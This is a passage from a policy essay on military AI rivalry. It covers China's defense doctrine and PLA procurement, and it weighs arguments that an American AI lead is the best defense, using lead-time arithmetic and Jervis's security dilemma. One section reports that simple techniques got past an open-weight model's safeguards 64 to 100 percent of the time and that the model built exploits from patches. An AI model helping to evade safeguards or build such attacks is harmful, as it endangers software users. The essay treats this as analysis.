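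A defensive strategy can include attacks. Ukraine is defending itself against Russia and also strikes deep inside Russian territory, and few people would call it the aggressor. The difficulty with active defense is deciding what counts as being attacked. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, argued in its 2001 edition that a country whose sovereignty has been violated may fire the first shot tactically, because the other side has already fired the first shot politically. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and called the invasion a counterattack in self-defense. The 2019 white paper can therefore state that the People's Republic "has never started any war or conflict".

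Taiwan is the most important case. The white paper lists opposing and containing Taiwanese independence among the aims of national defense, and it does not rule out force. Beijing could therefore describe an invasion as defensive even if Taiwan had declared independence peacefully, though the Taiwanese would be unlikely to experience it that way.

AI fits the offensive half of the doctrine well. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes the PLA's plan to paralyze an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts, an approach known as system destruction warfare. The PLA wants to use AI to find the weak points in these targets. Such a plan probably works best early, before the enemy has scattered its forces or repaired its networks. A government could sincerely intend to wait for the other side to start a war and still have an army whose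 methods reward striking quickly.

The phrase "active defense" doesn't show whether China's aim is absolute or relative, because that depends on the kind of war in question. To deter an attack on the mainland, China needs enough force to make the attack fail or to punish the attacker. Taking Taiwan against American resistance would require China to be stronger than the United States in the waters around the island, at least for as long as the landing took.

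### Refusing an arms race while joining one

In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government's first arms control white paper in 20 years. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares it with the 1995 and 2005 editions and finds a new chapter on emerging fields, including AI. In that chapter, the government states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The same sentence says that China is advancing its "military intelligence", which here means intelligentization, not spying.

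The two halves of the sentence are compatible only if an "arms race" means something narrower than building what other armies build. The government says it sets its pace by national needs and by "global military revolution trends". A program that follows trends abroad has to speed up when other countries do. In its AI Action Plan, the White House similarly told the Pentagon to adjust its adoption of AI to what rivals were doing.

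In the white paper, the Chinese government accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", and it later attributes Golden Dome to the same country. It says that such missile defenses blur the line between defense and strategic offense. This is the problem with interceptors described earlier, from the perspective of a power that fears losing its ability to retaliate. The complaint would carry more weight if China's own arsenal were not growing. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, the white paper "tries hard" to reconcile a growing nuclear force with the image of a responsible power. Chinese analysts have long argued that American missile defense is one of the main reasons for the growth.

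China's commitments on military AI are general. It says that weapons should stay under human control, people should bear final responsibility, and major countries should be prudent. It wants a framework that every country can join, but does not offer to give up any particular system.

China's civilian diplomacy on AI leaves out military uses. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs three days after the American AI Action Plan, calls AI an "international public good". Its 13 points would make the United Nations the main channel for governing AI and help developing countries build data centers and train staff. None of them deals with military AI. A year later Chinese ministries added a plan for international cooperation that covers data, computing power and open-source software, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to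 step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Sharing AI technology also serves China's strategic interests. Because China is subject to American chip controls, it benefits from the 2025 plan's principle that governments should remove technology barriers. The plan calls for an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology and does not specify who decides what is sensitive. Trump's advisers want the world to build on American open-weight models, while Chinese officials want it to use open-source software and jointly built infrastructure. Poorer countries might benefit from either offer, and the supplier would gain influence in both cases.

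At home, China uses more military language. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities to 2030, is the first since the United States and its partners restricted chip sales. Policy Circle's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan bets on tech-led global power* cites a Reuters count of more than 50 mentions of AI in the plan. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares its defense chapters with those of earlier plans under Xi Jinping. The new plan is the first to mention unmanned and intelligent warfare, an "intelligentized military system", and "green channels", which are fast routes for civilian technology to reach the armed forces.

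Tang examines what is repeated as closely as what is new. Xi's government has promoted the merging of civilian and military technology for years, yet the army's own newspaper warned in 2019 that progress in some regions was slow or had stalled. The need for green channels implies that the ordinary ones have not worked. But Tang warns against taking comfort from this, because the PLA improved a great deal over the past decade despite its inefficiency, and new regulations make it harder for officers to comply only on paper.

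### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement records are a useful check on white papers because buyers write them to get something delivered. Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

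Many of the requests were for ways around American strengths. The PLA asked for software to recognize submarines from underwater sound, predictions of the temperature layers that bend sonar waves, and systems that combine satellite, radar and video data to follow ships. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could sink much of an invasion fleet, so finding them matters both for a war over Taiwan and for protecting the Chinese coast. The requests don't show which purpose came first.

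Other PLA requests were more clearly offensive or protective. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Another wanted a library of faces, voices and scenes, in at least ten languages, for making deepfakes. The PLA also asked for tools to detect deepfakes, catch intruders on its networks and test encryption against quantum computers. Several requests were for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, which would help in attacking it. Probasco and colleagues caution that the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that software detects.

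In its 2025 white paper, the Chinese government insisted that people, rather than weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. Yet the PLA's doubts about its own officers' judgment seem to make it especially keen on software that advises commanders. A commander who defers to the software because of those doubts would be in control only formally.

The requests are better evidence of intentions than of strength. Most were for small sums, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon, so they look like trials. Probasco and colleagues could not see classified orders, and they don't know which projects produced anything that works.

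Contract awards are better evidence of results than requests are. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related awards to 1,560 organizations from the same two years. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two, close to three-quarters were newer suppliers that declared no state ownership. But older suppliers still led the market, and 11 of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutes with defense ties.

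At a parade in September 2025, China's army displayed ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft built to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade proves that the vehicles exist and that China wants foreigners to see them, but not that they can find a target when someone is jamming their signals.

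Together, the records are consistent with China trying to catch up where the United States is strongest. That is compatible with its defensive language, since a weaker power can seek equality for its own protection. But CSET also found that China's top leaders believe closer ties between the army and civilian industry will let the PLA "match and eventually surpass" American military capabilities. This is harder to reconcile with a purely defensive aim, which would require only matching them.

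### How Chinese analysts read Washington

Within three weeks of NSPM-11, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a detailed, measured commentary on it, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). They don't speak for the government, though Chinese academics have limited freedom to depart from its line. They quote Michael Horowitz on continuity with the Biden years and write more about who controls American AI companies than about the promise of a decisive advantage.

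According to Fudan researchers, Trump first removed Biden's rules, then directed computing power and data toward national goals, and in 2026 began to intervene directly in how companies supply their models. NSPM-11 forbids suppliers to disable or alter a system without the government's approval. An American official would see this as a way to keep systems reliable in wartime, but the Fudan researchers take it to mean that the state is absorbing the industry, which makes its products look more like instruments of state power. American officials have long made a similar argument about Chinese companies.

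The researchers also think Washington now sees frontier AI as both an asset of national power and a source of "symmetrical security exposure". Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of software flaws. The United States gains from having such a model, but similar models could find flaws in its own networks. On this reading, fear as well as ambition contributed to NSPM-11, a more charitable view than a hostile analyst would have taken.

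They are more critical of the limits on American power. They call the red lines in NSPM-11 "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment" because the memorandum doesn't specify whether Congress, the courts or the executive branch has the authority to draw them. They add that a classified annex will contain the detailed rules for autonomous weapons. Foreign governments won't be able to read these rules, so the rules can't reassure them.

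They expect something close to a security dilemma. Rivals know little about how far each side has deployed AI or how closely humans supervise it, and they lack settled channels for reporting accidents. When one country speeds up, others will probably feel pressure to follow. Fudan University blames the United States for this and says little about the PLA's own buying, which had been under way for years before Trump signed anything. But a reader in Washington could describe the effect of the PLA's requests in the same way.

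### Countries that cannot dominate

The same commentary recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department placed Anthropic's two newest models under export controls that covered every foreign person, including allies. Anthropic switched the models off worldwide while it looked for a way to restore access. The episode worried US allies as much as rivals. An allied agency that had built its cyber defenses on the models would have lost access to them overnight.

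Few governments can respond by building better AI. The rest can lead in a narrow field, pool resources with other countries, or make sure that nobody can cut off their access to AI, and most do some of all three.

Britain's Ministry of Defence acknowledges its limits in its 2022 Defence AI Strategy, which aims to make it the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defense organization in AI "for our size". The aim is to outperform others, but only those of similar size. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 treats Russia as the most pressing threat and puts NATO first. Its main digital project is a "targeting web" due in 2027, which would link sensors to weapons so that, for example, a ship could fire at a target a drone had spotted.

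The British government also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, most of them American. In February 2025, ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and focused it on threats such as the use of AI to launch cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons. The tests let Britain learn early what the best models can do without having to build one. They depend on the companies' cooperation, which the American government could make difficult if it wanted to withhold a model.

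The European Union talks about readiness and technological sovereignty. In a March 2025 white paper, the European Commission said Europe should be able to deter a major attack by 2030, with Russia plainly in mind, and listed AI among the capability gaps to fill. The rules of a €150 billion loan program for buying arms promote sovereignty. Components from outside the EU and a few partner countries may generally make up no more than 35 percent of a product's cost. For complex systems, including military AI, the supplier must be able to change the design without a foreign government's permission. This aim is absolute, since Europe would lose nothing if India or Japan became equally independent. Pursuing it will also cost money, because the cheapest or best component may well be American.

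NATO's AI policy combines defense and dominance. In its 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, NATO asks members to adopt AI quickly, keep their systems compatible and follow six principles of responsible use, including lawfulness and reliability. The alliance describes itself as defensive, but it also wants to keep its military edge, and in 2025 it bought a version of Maven, the American targeting platform, from Palantir. For small members such as Estonia, a share in American superiority is the most effective defense available, but it also makes them dependent on Washington, a dependence the EU is trying to reduce.

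The best-known statement in this debate came from Vladimir Putin, who told schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. People who quote him usually leave out that he also said a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its knowledge. Since then, Russia has fallen far behind the United States and China in advanced models and chips. People now cite the remark mainly to justify other countries' programs.

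Presenting 75 new military AI products in 2022, India's defense minister, Rajnath Singh, cited Putin and said that India had no wish to rule the world but must develop AI so that no country could think of ruling India. As Singh stated it, this aim does not require India to be ahead of other countries. But India has a strong neighbor in China and a hostile one in Pakistan, and enough AI to hold off China could look like superiority to Pakistan. India has also kept its freedom to build autonomous weapons, and was one of the few countries to vote against a UN resolution on them in 2023.

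### Where the aims differ

China and the United States describe AI differently, but some of the difference is only in wording. The State Council's "primary AI innovation center" and Trump's "global AI dominance" both mean being first in AI. China's offer of AI as an "international public good" and the American offer of a technology ecosystem for allies are both ways to recruit users. Both governments say they arm to keep the peace, and both match their pace to their rivals'.

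China and the United States have conflicting aims over Taiwan that better wording would not resolve. China wants to bring the island under its rule and will not rule out force. The United States wants to be able to stop an attack along the First Island Chain. Each needs to be strong enough in those waters to defeat the other's plan, so an AI capability that satisfies one will alarm the other, even if each sincerely calls its own capabilities defensive.

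The United States and China also differ over how far military superiority should extend. American presidents have asked for an advantage over all adversaries, everywhere. China's published goals go no further than "world-class forces", and it says it does not seek a sphere of influence. China may be showing restraint, or it may be limiting its stated goals because its military still trails. It won't be possible to tell which from the documents until China has the means to seek more.

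Middle powers such as Britain, the EU and India would like to be ahead in AI where they can, but unlike the United States and China, they mainly want to avoid being attacked, coerced or cut off. They could achieve that in a world where several countries had equally good AI, which neither the United States nor China has described as its goal.

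## The argument that a lead in AI is the best defense

Many American officials and AI developers think the United States, unlike the middle powers, could not be safe if its rivals were equally strong in AI, and that its best protection is to stay ahead. If they are right, the leading country hardly has to choose between defense and dominance, because even a government that wanted only protection would have to seek a lead.

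Put as strongly as possible, the argument has five premises:

1. Rivals will build powerful AI whatever the United States does.
2. The same models and computing power serve attack and defense, so a country that falls behind in AI becomes worse at both.
3. Clear superiority in AI deters rivals from attacking.
4. A lead gives its holder time to make AI safe before anyone catches up.
5. The leading country will use its power with restraint.

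If rivals will build powerful AI anyway, the United States can't protect itself by going without it, and if attack and defense need the same models, it can't build only defensive ones. It hopes a lead will deter rivals and give it time for safety work. A government that cared only about its own citizens could want the lead without assuming that the leader will use its power with restraint. Its allies would need that assumption to want it ahead, and a rival that expected the leader to abuse its power would have less reason to accept second place.

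### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to holding all five premises. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind such predictions. AI systems will at some point do most AI research, and the first country to reach that point will improve its systems faster than any other can, so even a small lead will keep growing. That country could use its better AI to design new weapons, disable an enemy's networks and build missile defenses that work against a nuclear attack.

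Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of China's internal affairs, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI. It would secure its own supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them and build "robust military superiority". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that the plan also has an economic side, in which the coalition shares the benefits of AI with countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026),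 Amodei calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "inevitable". Anthropic would profit from a policy that kept American models ahead, though that doesn't make Amodei wrong.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes a narrower case that does not depend on superintelligence. On November 20, 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead. He called that lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

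Some of Bessent's other remarks are reasons to keep up with China, but they don't show that the United States needs a lead. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he added that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). The United States could avoid both outcomes by staying level with China, though a cautious government might still want a margin because AI is so hard to measure.

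### Whether rivals will build it anyway

China's record supports the first premise. In 2017, its cabinet set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation, well before "global AI dominance" became American policy. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told senators that the United States had a "comfortable" lead in 2020 but that the gap had begun to "close significantly" by 2024, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead*.

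*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that predictions of a race help to bring one about. It argues that when influential people describe AI as a matter of national survival, governments turn to military force and the balance of power, and the world becomes more like the dangerous one Aschenbrenner describes. The next section examines economists' and game theorists' models of such races.

Bessent unintentionally raised another objection. He told Congress in September that Chinese firms distill from closed American models, as Revell (2026) reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. If so, part of China's speed comes from American progress, and faster American progress also speeds up China's.

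Distillation helps a company approach the best model, but China also has its own engineers, chip designers and military buyers, who would keep working without American models to copy, though more slowly. The premise is probably right that China will have powerful AI, but it is wrong if it means that American choices don't affect how soon. When the lead is a matter of months, a change in China's timing could matter a great deal.

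### Whether a better model protects anyone

Cyberattacks, Bessent's example, are a good test of the second premise. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger, but its basic point about the spread of these abilities matches independent measurements.

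The ability to find flaws helped both attackers and defenders, as the premise predicts, and having the better model first let defenders start earlier. But the model protected people only if someone used it to find a flaw, someone else repaired the flaw, and the repair reached users before attackers had a similar model. A hospital that never updates its software therefore benefits very little from America's lead.

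Software patches can also help attackers until they reach users. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks by working backward from patches that had not yet reached Firefox users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

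Bessent could reply that without an American lead, defenders would have had no head start. If attackers had been first to get such a model, they might have had those five months to themselves. This is a strong reply, but it justifies a lead only for as long as the repairs take. It also suggests that once a country has the best model, its government may do more good by spending the next dollar on installing patches than on training an even better model.

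### Whether superiority deters

Nuclear weapons offer the best historical comparison, because the United States had far more of them than the Soviet Union for much of the Cold War. Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether that lead restrained its rivals. It did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, or China, which had none, from sending its army against American troops in Korea in 1950. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union had roughly an eighth as many warheads as the United States and took its missiles out of Cuba. But the gap in warheads may not have been the reason, because American ships and aircraft were also much stronger around Cuba, and President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

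In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which nuclear-armed states faced each other. He divided them into 52 observations, each recording how one state fared against one opponent. States with more warheads than their opponent won 54 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for states with fewer. The advantage remained after Kroenig adjusted for other differences, such as conventional strength.

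Kroenig explains the result by treating a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Each side takes steps that make war slightly more likely, until one gives way. The side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can bear more risk, so it tends to hold out longer.

The sample is effectively smaller than 52 observations because each pair of states appears twice, once from each side, and one state's win usually means the other's loss. With only 20 crises, several between the same two superpowers, judging a few outcomes differently could change the percentages noticeably.

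Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue. They examined 210 coercive threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behavior or give something up, and threatened force if it refused. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time and other states about 32 percent. After adjusting for differences between the cases, they found that nuclear weapons gave no advantage. They argue that a nuclear threat over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would have serious consequences for the attacker and do damage far out of proportion to what it stood to gain.

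Both studies could be right. Kroenig asked whether having more warheads helps when both sides have some, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly asked whether having any helps a state force concessions from others. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons are useful for the separate task of deterring attack. Neither dataset can include the attacks that a government considered but never began, which are the most important successes for deterrence. Kroenig's result is therefore some evidence that the country with more warheads does better once a crisis has started, but weaker evidence that its advantage prevents crises.

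Each finding applies to AI only if the explanation behind it does too. Kroenig argues that the superior side holds out because it would suffer less in a war. A lead in software for planning or intelligence wouldn't protect American cities from Chinese missiles. An AI system that could find and destroy those missiles before they were launched might, but that would be a decisive strategic advantage, which has its own dangers. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats fail because nobody expects the state to carry them out. A threat to shut down a port's computers is easier to believe, so a lead in AI might be more useful for coercion than a lead in warheads.

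Superiority also has to be visible to deter a rival. Soviet leaders in 1962 knew they had far fewer warheads, but Chinese leaders may not know how far behind they are in AI, or may think they will catch up before a crisis ends. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and a skeptic on the Lowy Institute's site argues that the United States may be no better able to keep a monopoly on AI unless its lead is immediately decisive.

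Bessent also sees a diplomatic benefit. He told a New York audience in June that China is willing to discuss AI because the United States leads, as the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *美财长大放厥词* (2026). He may be right, but rivals can also be willing to negotiate when they are roughly equal. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviets had largely caught up.

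### How much time the lead could buy

Aschenbrenner himself thought the size of the lead mattered a great deal for safety. He wrote that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, in contrast to a lead of one to two months. Recent measurements of the lead fall between these two ranges, mostly closer to the shorter one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first scored as well as the best open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when the model's weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

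The gap in cyber capability is longer. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the open model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that earlier open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

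These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but companies in both countries may have stronger models that they haven't released, as Raschka points out for labs in general. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers prepare their models for tests they can see. If so, the public scores understate the American lead.

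Suppose the United States leads China by either three months or seven, and China keeps improving at the pace the United States normally would. If American labs halt progress completely to work on safety, they lose one month of lead every month, so the lead lasts three or seven months. If they continue at half speed, they lose half a month every month, so it lasts six or fourteen months. In general, the lead lasts for its length divided by the share of normal progress the labs give up.

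| Pace of American progress during the safety work | A three-month lead lasts | A seven-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 3 months | 7 months |
| Half the normal pace | 6 months | 14 months |
| 80 percent of the normal pace | 15 months | 35 months |
| 95 percent of the normal pace | 5 years | nearly 12 years |

At the end of each period, the two countries would be level. A government that insisted on staying a month ahead could stop completely for only two months or six. Two months is enough to run more tests on a finished model, but probably too short to solve a research problem such as explaining why models behave as they do, since nobody knows how long that will take.

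By the table's figures, modest safety measures would reduce the American lead much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the rules Americans have debated, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would not eliminate the lead. Even a rule that slowed every American lab by 5 percent would take five years to use up three months of it. If China depends partly on distillation, the lead would last longer, because China would slow down as the models it copies from stopped improving. Holding back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, reduces the lead even less, because its developers can keep working on the next one.

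American companies would have trouble using the national lead for a long pause, because they have almost no lead over each other. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 169 on Epoch's general index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. If one company paused alone for three months, another American company would probably overtake it before a Chinese one did. The companies could use those three months for safety only if the government, or an agreement among them, slowed them all together.

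If AI takes over AI research, as Aschenbrenner predicts, the United States could extend its lead and pause for longer. Suppose American research runs at ten times China's pace for one month. A three-month lead would grow to twelve months, measured by the time China would need to catch up, and the United States could then pause for a year without falling behind. But it would have made ten months' worth of progress in a single month before doing the safety work that the pause was for.

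The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that racing China to build AGI is against American security interests, whatever one's politics, because nobody yet knows how to control it. On this view, the country that wins the race doesn't get the power it was racing for. Amodei and Aschenbrenner would answer that a cautious leader has a better chance of learning to control AGI than a reckless one. That is plausible if the leader stops in time, but a government that believes its safety depends on its lead will find it hard to give up any of that lead.

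### Whether the leader would hold back

Aschenbrenner and Amodei have different ideas of restraint. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei's coalition would reward countries for supporting its efforts to promote democracy, and Amodei hopes it could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. Chinese leaders remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up. They would have to guess which policy a victorious United States would follow, and they could not enforce either one after it had won.

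Supporters of the argument can fairly point out that the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet nuclear program or to dictate terms to Moscow. But it may have lacked the means as much as the desire, because it had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. A country with a decisive lead in AI would not lack the means.

There is also reason to doubt that the leading state would use its power well at home. Amadori and colleagues question whether a state that won the race could keep its political system stable. Amodei finds it "deeply unclear" whether existing social and political systems are mature enough to wield so much power. The question has since arisen in a dispute between his company, Anthropic, and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which Segal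 calls an apparent bid to punish it and intimidate others. The Pentagon argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use military technology. This principle is reasonable, but it leaves each government to restrain itself.

Amodei's coalition might check how Washington uses its lead, since allies could object. There is little sign of this so far. The Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's newest models covered allies as well as rivals. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

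## The argument that seeking dominance makes states less secure

Advocates of an American lead mostly take China's behavior as given. Critics reply that China responds to what the United States does, so a program meant to make Americans safer may leave them facing a better-armed and more frightened rival. This problem is called the security dilemma, and the standard account of it is nearly fifty years old.

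### Jervis's two variables

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that householders can bar their windows without threatening anyone except burglars, but states can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring anyone nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because Germany did aim its fleet at Britain, but the British often overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germans.

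The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offense–defense balance, which Jervis measures partly by how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. Suppose it must spend 50 cents. If one state adds $1 billion of attacking forces, the other can restore its safety for $500 million. If the first state feels threatened by that and responds in the same proportion, it spends another $250 million. Each step is half the last, so the total never reaches $2 billion. If the required amount is $1.50 instead, the second step costs $1.5 billion and the third $2.25 billion, and the buildup has no natural stopping point. The balance also affects whether it is better to strike first or wait, and therefore how easily a crisis turns into a war.

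The other variable is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a state can buy protection without alarming its neighbors, and an aggressor reveals itself by what it buys. Jervis's example is nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not be used to find other submarines, so they served mainly for retaliation. Land-based missiles could both retaliate and destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so a rival could not infer much about their owner's intentions from seeing them.

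Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": even peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can probably all be fairly safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning of it | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces |

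Jervis thinks most of history resembles the top right. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left, but only because its leaders misjudged the technology. They expected a quick victory for whoever attacked first, but trenches and machine guns had given the defense an overwhelming advantage. Their belief was enough to produce arms races and a rush to mobilize.

### Which world AI resembles

Most military AI belongs in the top row. Targeting systems and models that find software flaws, for example, are useful for both attack and defense. A foreign government could count every chip in a data center and still not know what the chips were for. Backup power supplies and other resilience measures are exceptions.

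The column is harder to choose, since it is still unclear whether AI favors attack or defense. An online essay, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, places AI in the doubly dangerous world, but it compares developers' work on capabilities with their work on safety, rather than attack with defense between states. The evidence supports, at most, placing AI somewhere in the top row. That is still worrying, because a government that doesn't know which column it is in may plan for the worse one, as European governments did in 1914.

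Even Jervis's ranking of the worlds is open to dispute. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when the defense has a strong advantage, as Jervis would expect. But as attack becomes easier, their welfare first falls and then partly recovers, so they are worst off somewhere in the middle. If this is right, technology that makes attack only slightly harder could leave states worse off.

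### A game between two states

Jervis uses two simple games to explain the choice between restraint and arming. Putting numbers on them shows why reasonable people disagree about AI. Suppose two states each decide whether to race for a lead or hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same ones.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
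| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, but a state that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only if *p* exceeds two thirds. Two states that both want restraint will race if each thinks the other only 60 percent likely to hold back. Jervis calls this game the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase rabbits alone.

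If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. Each state races even if it is certain that the other will not, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

Much of the policy dispute is about whether the payoff for racing alone is 3 or 5. Someone who expects the "decisive and enduring" advantage that Trump's 2026 memorandum promises will put it at 5 or more. Someone who expects the lead to disappear within months will choose a lower number. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) support the lower number, arguing that competition in AI has no finish line and that the leader's progress helps its rivals catch up. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the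 approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on practical knowledge that is hard to copy. A lead in AI could also last if AI systems improved themselves at an accelerating rate, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. The lower payoff is therefore more plausible for a lead in models than for a lead in chips, and it is least certain for a lead in AI that does AI research.

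The case for restraint also depends on the payoff for being left behind, and Jervis thinks fear of being left behind drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If that payoff were −4, because the winner could dictate terms, restraint in the first game would require a six-in-seven chance that the rival would hold back. If it were 1, an even chance would be enough. A country can therefore make restraint less risky for itself by making second place survivable, for example with secure retaliatory forces and networks that recover quickly from attack. Jervis warns that a country that makes itself safe by overpowering everyone else leaves its neighbors more frightened than before.

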